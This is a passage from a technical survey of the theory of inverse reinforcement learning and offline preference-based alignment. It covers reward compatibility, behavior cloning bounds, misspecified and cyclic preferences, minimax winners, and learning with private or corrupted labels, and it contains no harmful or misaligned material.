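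Learning the exact feasible set becomes impractical when there are many states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove this with a one-step problem that has two actions and S states. The first action's reward is the same unknown number θ in every state, and the second action always earns 0. Every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible if the expert takes the first action in every state, but only θ = 0 is feasible if the expert takes the second action in even one state. The learner must therefore see the expert's choice in all S states to tell these cases apart, even though the reward has only one unknown parameter.

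A single exception in a million equally common states should hardly matter. Lazzati and colleagues therefore grade each reward by its noncompatibility,

J*(r) − J(π_E; r),

where π_E is the expert's policy and J*(r) is the highest expected total that any policy can earn under r. This is how much the expert would lose if r were the true reward. The feasible set contains exactly the rewards with a noncompatibility of zero. In the example with one exception, θ = 1 is infeasible but has a noncompatibility of only 0.000001.

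The average total reward of the recorded demonstrations gives an estimate of J(π_E; r). Estimating J*(r) requires knowledge of the transitions. If the learner can explore, about H⁵d²/ε² trajectories are enough for this when rewards and transitions are linear in d features, up to logarithms, and the number of states does not matter. The offline result covers only finite problems. It requires versions of noncompatibility that allow for unknown transitions, and the corresponding number of trajectories is about

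H⁴ S / (ε² p_min),

where p_min is small if the data rarely visit some of the combinations they cover. The same rates hold for an expert who is not optimal, if the analyst knows a range that contains the expert's loss.

Low noncompatibility does not make a reward safe to optimize. In an example from the paper, an expert offered a muffin, a cake or a soup eats the muffin. One candidate reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup, and another swaps the values of the cake and the soup. Both have a noncompatibility of 0.01. A learner that maximizes the first reward eats the cake and loses 1 if the second reward is correct. A learner that copies the expert loses only 0.01 under either reward.

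### What a learned reward adds to copying

The simplest alternative to IRL is behavior cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions without estimating a reward. If the expert is optimal and the environment stays the same, a learned reward cannot yield a better policy than a successful copy. By definition, no policy earns more than the expert under any reward in the feasible set. A pessimistic learner that compares policies with the expert across this whole set can therefore at best match the expert.

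Copying also has a simple guarantee in small problems. Suppose the expert is deterministic, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the learner repeats the recorded action in every recorded state and step. Then

expected loss ≤ S H² / (e n), where e ≈ 2.718.

The copy matches the expert until it reaches a state missing from the data for that step, after which it can lose at most H. If the expert visits a state with probability x at a given step, the chance that all n demonstrations miss it and the next trajectory visits it is x(1 − x)^n, which is at most 1/(en). Summing this over the S states and H steps, then multiplying by the maximum loss H, gives the bound.

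With 100 states, 20 steps and 100,000 demonstrations, the copied policy loses at most 0.15 on average. For the same accuracy, Zhao and colleagues' expression H³S/ε² is about 37 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Both are upper bounds, so they do not prove that IRL needs more data, but they give no reason to prefer IRL here.

The safest choice of V and g in Zhao and colleagues' formula also amounts to copying the expert. This choice sets V to zero and g to the number of steps remaining, so the reward is zero for the expert's actions and minus the number of remaining steps for all others. When true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a mistake can reduce the total reward by at most the number of remaining steps. A policy's loss under this function is therefore at least its loss under the expert's true reward, whatever that reward is.

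Lazzati and colleagues (2024) prove a related limit for data that contain only a deterministic expert's trajectories. In every state the expert visits, any reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action. This is because an untried action might lead to the same next states as the expert's action, and if it also had a higher immediate reward, the expert would not be optimal. A learner that always took the action with the highest immediate reward would therefore copy the expert, except where actions tie.

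Extra data from a worse policy can remove this limit. If the learner knows where another action leads, and its next states differ from those of the expert's action, some reward in the inner set gives the other action a higher immediate reward. Once a few recorded trips show that the right road leads to the city, the inner set also includes the reward that gives 1 for the lake and 0.5 for turning right. Under this reward, the driver turns left because giving up 0.5 at the fork earns 1 at the lake, a reason that a copied policy does not contain.

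A learned reward can also help when the expert makes mistakes. A perfect copy of the person in the left–right task earns 0.77 no matter how much data the learner has, while Li and colleagues' theorem implies that the reward earned by DCPPO approaches 1 as the data grows. This advantage depends on the choice model being correct. If the person went left because they disliked something on the right, rather than because they expected to err there, the inferred reward would be wrong.

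The clearest reason to learn a reward is to use it in a new environment, where the expert's old actions may no longer be good. Zhao and colleagues extend their guarantees to this case by defining coefficients, modeled on single-policy concentrability, that measure how similar the two environments are. The number of trajectories needed is polynomial in these coefficients. But the guarantee again holds for each V and g separately, so it limits the error in estimating a given reward without determining which reward the expert has. At the swapped fork, the destination and habit functions still lead to opposite turns, even if the learner knows both perfectly.

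Only further information can resolve this. Researchers have proposed using demonstrations from several environments or several experts, or adding other kinds of human feedback. At the fork, a driver who wants to reach the lake now turns right because of the roadworks. One trip after the change would therefore be enough to tell the two functions apart, if the driver knows about the change and makes no mistake. A direct comparison between the lake and the city would also be enough.

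## When the preference model or the data is wrong

The argument for pessimism requires a valid lower bound on each policy's value. A confidence set provides this bound if it contains the true reward, which it cannot do when the true reward is outside the reward class.

### A reward class that leaves out the truth

Suppose an assistant can give a detailed or a brief answer. The detailed answer is better by 1 on three quarters of prompts and worse by 4 on the rest, where people want a quick yes or no. The analyst's reward class gives the detailed answer the same advantage x on every prompt.

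Always answering in detail is worse than always answering briefly, because its true average advantage is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25. But the detailed answer wins 73 percent of comparisons on the first kind of prompt and 2 percent on the second, or 55.3 percent overall, so the maximum likelihood estimate of x approaches 0.21.

Pessimism helps only while data are scarce. With 100 comparisons and the expected win rate, a 95 percent interval for x runs from about −0.18 to 0.61, so a learner whose baseline is the brief answer keeps it. With 1,000 comparisons, the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.34. The supposed worst case for the detailed answer is now positive, so the learner switches to it with high confidence, even though it is the worse policy. Every comparison includes both answers, so the error does not come from poor coverage.

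The Bradley-Terry model can fail in the same way when all prompts are alike but labelers differ. If a quarter of them dislike detail by 4 and the rest like it by 1, the win rate is again 55.3 percent and the average reward again favors the brief answer. The win rate would be nearly the same if the dislike were 3 instead of 4.

A wider confidence set can restore the lower bound approximately. Suppose the class contains a function whose reward gaps are all within ξ of the true ones. Its expected log-likelihood per comparison is at most ξ²/8 below that of the true reward, so the slack has to grow by about nξ²/8 to keep the function in the set. The larger set also admits functions whose predicted win rates are off by an amount of order ξ. In the proof for FREEHAND, this error adds a term of order C(π)κξ to the bound. The term does not shrink as n grows, and it is larger when coverage is poor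 or comparisons are nearly certain.

Published theorems with an explicit error term for misspecification mostly concern related problems. *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2021) studies learners that can explore. It enlarges the confidence parameter and, for exploration without rewards, obtains an irreducible error proportional to √ζ, where ζ is the misspecification error. For offline learning from observed rewards, *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a bound that grows linearly with the misspecification of the value functions, multiplied by a polynomial in the horizon and the number of features. This bound assumes that the data cover the whole state space.

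For preferences, *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) remarks that its proof would gain an additive term that depends on the error of the best policy in the class. The remark accompanies an online method and does not give the size of the term. None of these results applies to a pessimistic learner whose comparisons cover only one policy. The size of ξ is also hard to know in practice. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (2023) notes that realizability rarely holds and that the degree of violation is largely unknown.

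### Preferences that go in circles

Sometimes no reward function fits the preferences because they are cyclic. Suppose a third of labelers rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, a third rank them b, c, a, and a third rank them c, a, b. Each labeler is consistent, but two thirds of the labelers prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a.

A reward model fitted to these choices depends on which pairs the labelers saw. If they compare each pair equally often, all three fitted rewards are equal. If the dataset contains only comparisons of a with b and of b with c, the fitted reward of a exceeds that of c by 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, even though labelers prefer c to a two thirds of the time.

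A general preference model does not assume a reward and directly models the probability that one response beats another. As *SquareχPO* (2025) explains, the goal then becomes a minimax winner, also called a von Neumann winner, which is the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opposing policy. It is an equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit a response and the labeler picks the winner. In the symmetric cycle, the minimax winner gives each response a third of the time and wins half its comparisons against any policy.

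Let ℓ(π, π′) be twice the probability that π beats π′, minus 1, so that a tie is 0 and a certain win is 1. The duality gap replaces suboptimality:

DG(π) = max over π′ of ℓ(π′, π) − min over π′ of ℓ(π, π′).

The two terms are equal in size by symmetry, so the gap is twice the margin by which the best opponent beats π, and it is zero for a minimax winner. In the cycle, a policy that always gives response a loses to c by a margin of 1/3, so its gap is 2/3.

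### Why covering the winner is not enough

With a single reward, a pessimistic learner can match a good policy if the data cover that one policy. In a game, a policy's value also depends on its opponents. The table shows two problems where this dependence matters.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first response, problem 1 | Win rate of the first response, problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 50% | 50% |
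| a against c | 75% | 0% |
| b against c | 0% | 75% |

Always giving a is a minimax winner in problem 1, and always giving b is one in problem 2. Suppose π_ref gives a and b half the time each and never gives c. Each winner has a density ratio of only 2 relative to π_ref. But whenever the data compare two different responses, they compare a with b, and each wins half the time in both problems. No amount of data can therefore distinguish the two problems. The safest policy gives each response a third of the time, and in both problems some opponent beats it 58 percent of the time. Every policy has a duality gap of at least 1/3 in at least one of the two problems.

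Huang and colleagues constructed two problems, each with its own preference model, and proved that every method has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 in one of them, however many comparisons it uses. This holds even though the learner knows that one of the two models is correct and the largest density ratio of a minimax winner is at most 2.

The usual remedy is unilateral coverage. The data must cover the equilibrium policy against every policy that an opponent could switch to. In the example, comparisons of a with c would reveal which problem the learner faces. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, measure this coverage by

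C_uni = max over π of E[ D²(s, a, a′) ], with a drawn from π and a′ from the equilibrium policy,

with the same requirement when the players swap places. As in the results for a single reward with a KL penalty, D² measures how strongly two candidate functions can disagree about one comparison while nearly agreeing on the data.

This condition is demanding when the data come from a single language model. Suppose π_ref draws both responses in each pair independently. If the coefficient uses density ratios instead of D², it equals the equilibrium policy's largest density ratio times the all-policy coefficient, because the opponent may always give the rarest response. D² can be much smaller only if the class of preference functions is restricted.

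Zhang and colleagues report that Cui and Du showed in 2022 that offline learning in two-player zero-sum games needs unilateral coverage in the worst case. Huang and colleagues note that Cui and Du's examples do not apply directly to preferences, where the two players are interchangeable, so they built their own. They also give a self-play version of χPO that finds an approximate minimax winner under a local coverage condition, which they describe as stronger than single-policy coverage but much weaker than unilateral coverage.

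### Games with a KL penalty

Earlier methods for offline games used pessimism and had errors of order 1/√n. Zhang and colleagues obtain 1/n without it when both players pay a KL penalty of weight 1/η for leaving π_ref. Their method fits the payoff function by least squares and computes the equilibrium of the fitted game as if the fit were exact. If the class 𝒢 of payoff functions is finite and contains the true one, the regularized duality gap is with high probability at most of order

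(η + η³) C_uni log(|𝒢|/δ) / n.

As with a single reward, the KL penalty makes the loss grow with the square of the estimation error. The proof must also rule out large errors on the learned policy, which the data may not cover. Because the game is zero-sum, a payoff error that favors one player hurts the other by the same amount, so these errors cancel when both players move away from the equilibrium. Only errors in comparisons against the true equilibrium policy remain, and unilateral coverage controls those.

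The cubic factor matters at the settings developers use. With C_uni = 10, a million candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and a permitted gap of 0.1, the bound requires about 3,400 comparisons at η = 1 and 13 million at η = 20, each multiplied by an unspecified constant. Computing the equilibrium exactly can also take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues prove that T rounds of self-play, in which each player repeatedly adjusts to the other's current policy, add an error of order η/√T.

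The result applies to the regularized game. By the definition of the regularized payoff, the duality gap in plain win rates against opponents with a KL divergence of at most k exceeds the regularized gap by at most 2k/η. A plain gap of ε therefore requires η of order k/ε. The cubic factor in η then raises the number of comparisons to order k³C_uni/ε⁴, if C_uni stays bounded. Halving ε takes 16 times as many comparisons, so the fast rate does not carry over to plain win rates.

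Another difficulty is that nobody can check unilateral coverage without knowing the equilibrium. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, require the data to cover every deviation by one player while the others follow π_ref, which the developer knows. They treat games with m players whose interests need not be opposed, and observe each player's noisy reward. Their bound for a Nash equilibrium, in which the players act independently, is of order

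m η C e^(ηm) log(|𝒬|/δ) / n,

where C is the new coverage coefficient and |𝒬| is the number of candidate reward functions. The exponential factor is the price of moving from π_ref to the equilibrium. For two players it is 7.4 at η = 1, about 22,000 at η = 5 and above 10¹⁷ at η = 20. The greedy method for a single reward has a similar factor for the same reason.

No efficient algorithm is known for computing a Nash equilibrium of such games in general. Chen and Zhang therefore also analyze a simple iterative method that reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker solution in which players may coordinate. After T rounds, its error is of order 1/√n + 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. The method loses the fast rate because averaging over the rounds correlates the players' actions, so the first-order errors no longer cancel as they do when players act independently.

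### Labels flipped for privacy

A preference can reveal something personal, such as a political opinion. Local differential privacy randomizes each label before the developer sees it. The standard method, randomized response, keeps the true label with probability e^ν/(1 + e^ν) and flips it otherwise. Smaller values of the privacy parameter ν give more privacy. The developer receives the true label 73 percent of the time at ν = 1 and only 52 percent at ν = 0.1.

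Ignoring the flips would bias the fitted rewards. For two responses whose rewards differ by 1, the better one wins 73 percent of true labels but only 61 percent of private ones at ν = 1, which looks like a gap of 0.43. But the developer knows the flip probability and can build it into the likelihood. Weng and colleagues do this for χPO and prove that the loss relative to any comparator π is at most of order

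K(π) c √( log(|Π|/δ)/n ), where c = (e^ν + 1)/(e^ν − 1).

Here K(π) collects the factors that χPO already had, including the square root of the comparator's average density ratio. Weng and colleagues show that private labels do not require special losses in place of the likelihood. Earlier researchers had suggested that the likelihood loses efficiency on such labels and had designed losses to replace it.

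Privacy multiplies the error, but the error still vanishes as n grows. In effect, privacy divides the sample size by c². At ν = 1, 100,000 private comparisons are about as informative as 21,000 clean ones, and at ν = 0.1 they are about as informative as 250.

The number of samples needed also grows by a factor of c² when the goal includes a KL penalty. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) combines the corrected likelihood with a pessimistic penalty on each response. Under single-policy coverage, the method's regularized loss is of order c²/n, with the usual factors for η, coverage and the reward class. The paper also proves a lower bound with the same dependence on n and, for strong privacy, on ν.

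They tested the method on a model with 1 billion parameters and 38,821 training comparisons. The win rate was 53.8 percent before preference training, 53.0 percent after training at ν = 0.1, and 60.7 percent at ν = 2. By the c² rule, the training comparisons were equivalent to only about 97 clean ones at ν = 0.1, so the lack of improvement there is unsurprising. DPO on clean labels reached 70.4 percent, but it also differs from the private method in ways unrelated to privacy.

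### Labels that someone has corrupted

Random label flips with a known probability leave the better response ahead, but arbitrary corruption can erase its lead. In the Huber model, each label comes from an arbitrary unknown source with probability α. Suppose α is 5 percent and the true win rate of response A over response B is either 52 or 48 percent. If labels from the unknown source favor A 12 percent of the time in the first case and 88 percent in the second, the observed win rate is exactly 50 percent in both, so no number of comparisons can show which response is better.

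The bounds contain a matching term that does not vanish. *SquareχPO* fits win rates by squared error in place of the likelihood, and its original analysis gave a corruption term of order √α. Weng and colleagues analyze the same algorithm more carefully and reduce the loss to order

K(π) ( c √( log(|Π|/δ)/n ) + α ).

For α = 1 percent, the factor multiplying K(π) improves from 0.1 to 0.01. Lower bounds for simpler bandit problems show that the dependence on α, c and n is the best possible. The algorithm does not require α as an input.

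If the corruption comes after the privacy step rather than before it, the last term becomes cα. This is because the learner magnifies the labels to undo the random flips, which also magnifies the corruption. When α is 5 percent, cα is 0.11 at ν = 1 and 1.0 at ν = 0.1.

Coverage also multiplies the effect of corrupted labels. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, implicit reward gaps are at most 2, and the comparator's average density ratio is 10, then K(π) is about 47. One percent of bad labels contributes 0.47 times a constant, which is almost half the largest possible loss if the constant is 1. Weng and colleagues use squared error because a single bad label can change it only by a limited amount, while the change in log-likelihood is unbounded. They leave open whether the likelihood has a similar guarantee.

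Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, model corruption as an unknown shift in the reward gap of each comparison. Their method estimates the shifts along with the policy and penalizes their total size, so most estimates stay at zero. It also adds a pessimistic term like the one in RPO and a penalty on long responses. For a convex reward class with rewards between 0 and R, the loss is at most

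(G² + 1)(3 + e^R) √( (S + 5 log(𝒩/δ))/n ),

where G is a coverage coefficient, 𝒩 is a covering number and S is the sum of the absolute shifts over the whole dataset. The loss is measured with the KL and length penalties included.

Whether this error vanishes depends on how fast S grows with n. Take R = 1, G = 1, 𝒩 = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05. If 100 of a million labels have a shift of 4, then S is 400 and the bound is 0.25. If one percent of all labels have that shift, S grows in proportion to n and the bound never falls below 2.3, which is more than the range of the rewards.

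In an experiment on a model with about 7 billion parameters, the full method won 7.6 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, against 6.3 percent for DPO. Correcting for corruption alone gave 7.0 percent, while pessimism alone gave 5.5 percent, less than DPO. The differences are small and have no error bars.

### When the minimum accepts nothing

Pessimism can also fail when the reward class is correct and the labels are perfect. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a learner that must pick an acceptable response from k samples of a reference model. Rewards are 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for unacceptable ones, and every sampled response in the training data is labeled correctly. The reference model gives an acceptable response to each prompt with at least some fixed probability, so the k samples almost always include one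 when k is large enough.

The example has infinitely many prompts and two possible responses, first and second. Every reward function in the class has one exceptional prompt. On all other prompts, the first response is acceptable, and the second may or may not be. On the exceptional prompt, the second response is acceptable, and the first may or may not be. The learner does not know which prompt is exceptional.

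For a new prompt, the samples include both responses. Some functions that fit the training data accept only the first response. Others make this prompt the exception and accept only the second. The minimum over all fitting functions is therefore 0 for both responses, so the pessimistic rule gives no basis for choosing between them, even though Hanneke and colleagues let it discard functions that accept none of the samples.

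But the problem is easy to solve. A learner can give the first response whenever it is available, unless the training data show that it is unacceptable for that prompt. If the samples include an acceptable response, this rule fails only when the exceptional prompt has the first response among its samples and that combination never appeared in the training data. With m training prompts, the probability of failure is at most 1/(em), or about 0.04 percent for m = 1,000.

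Hanneke and colleagues solve the general problem with a tournament. The learner first trains a comparator to tell an acceptable response from an unacceptable one, then compares every pair of samples and returns the response with the most wins. If the comparator is right about every mixed pair, each acceptable response beats all the unacceptable ones, so an unacceptable response cannot get the most wins. The method works exactly when the class has a finite alignment dimension. This is the largest number of response pairs such that, however one response is chosen from each pair, some member of the class makes the chosen responses acceptable and the other response in each pair unacceptable. In the example it is 1, because only one prompt can be exceptional.

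This example does not contradict the general argument for pessimism. Zero is a valid lower bound for both responses, but it is too low to rank them. FREEHAND's theorem does not apply here because it requires a finite bracketing number, and the second response can be acceptable or not independently on each of infinitely many prompts.

Hanneke and colleagues' rule also minimizes separately for each response to each prompt, so a different function can supply the worst case each time. FREEHAND instead evaluates a whole policy under one function at a time. In a version of the example with 1,000 equally common prompts, any single function can make the first response unacceptable for only one prompt. The policy that always gives the first response therefore has a worst-case value of at least 0.999, and a learner that scores each whole policy by its worst case would find a policy at least that good.
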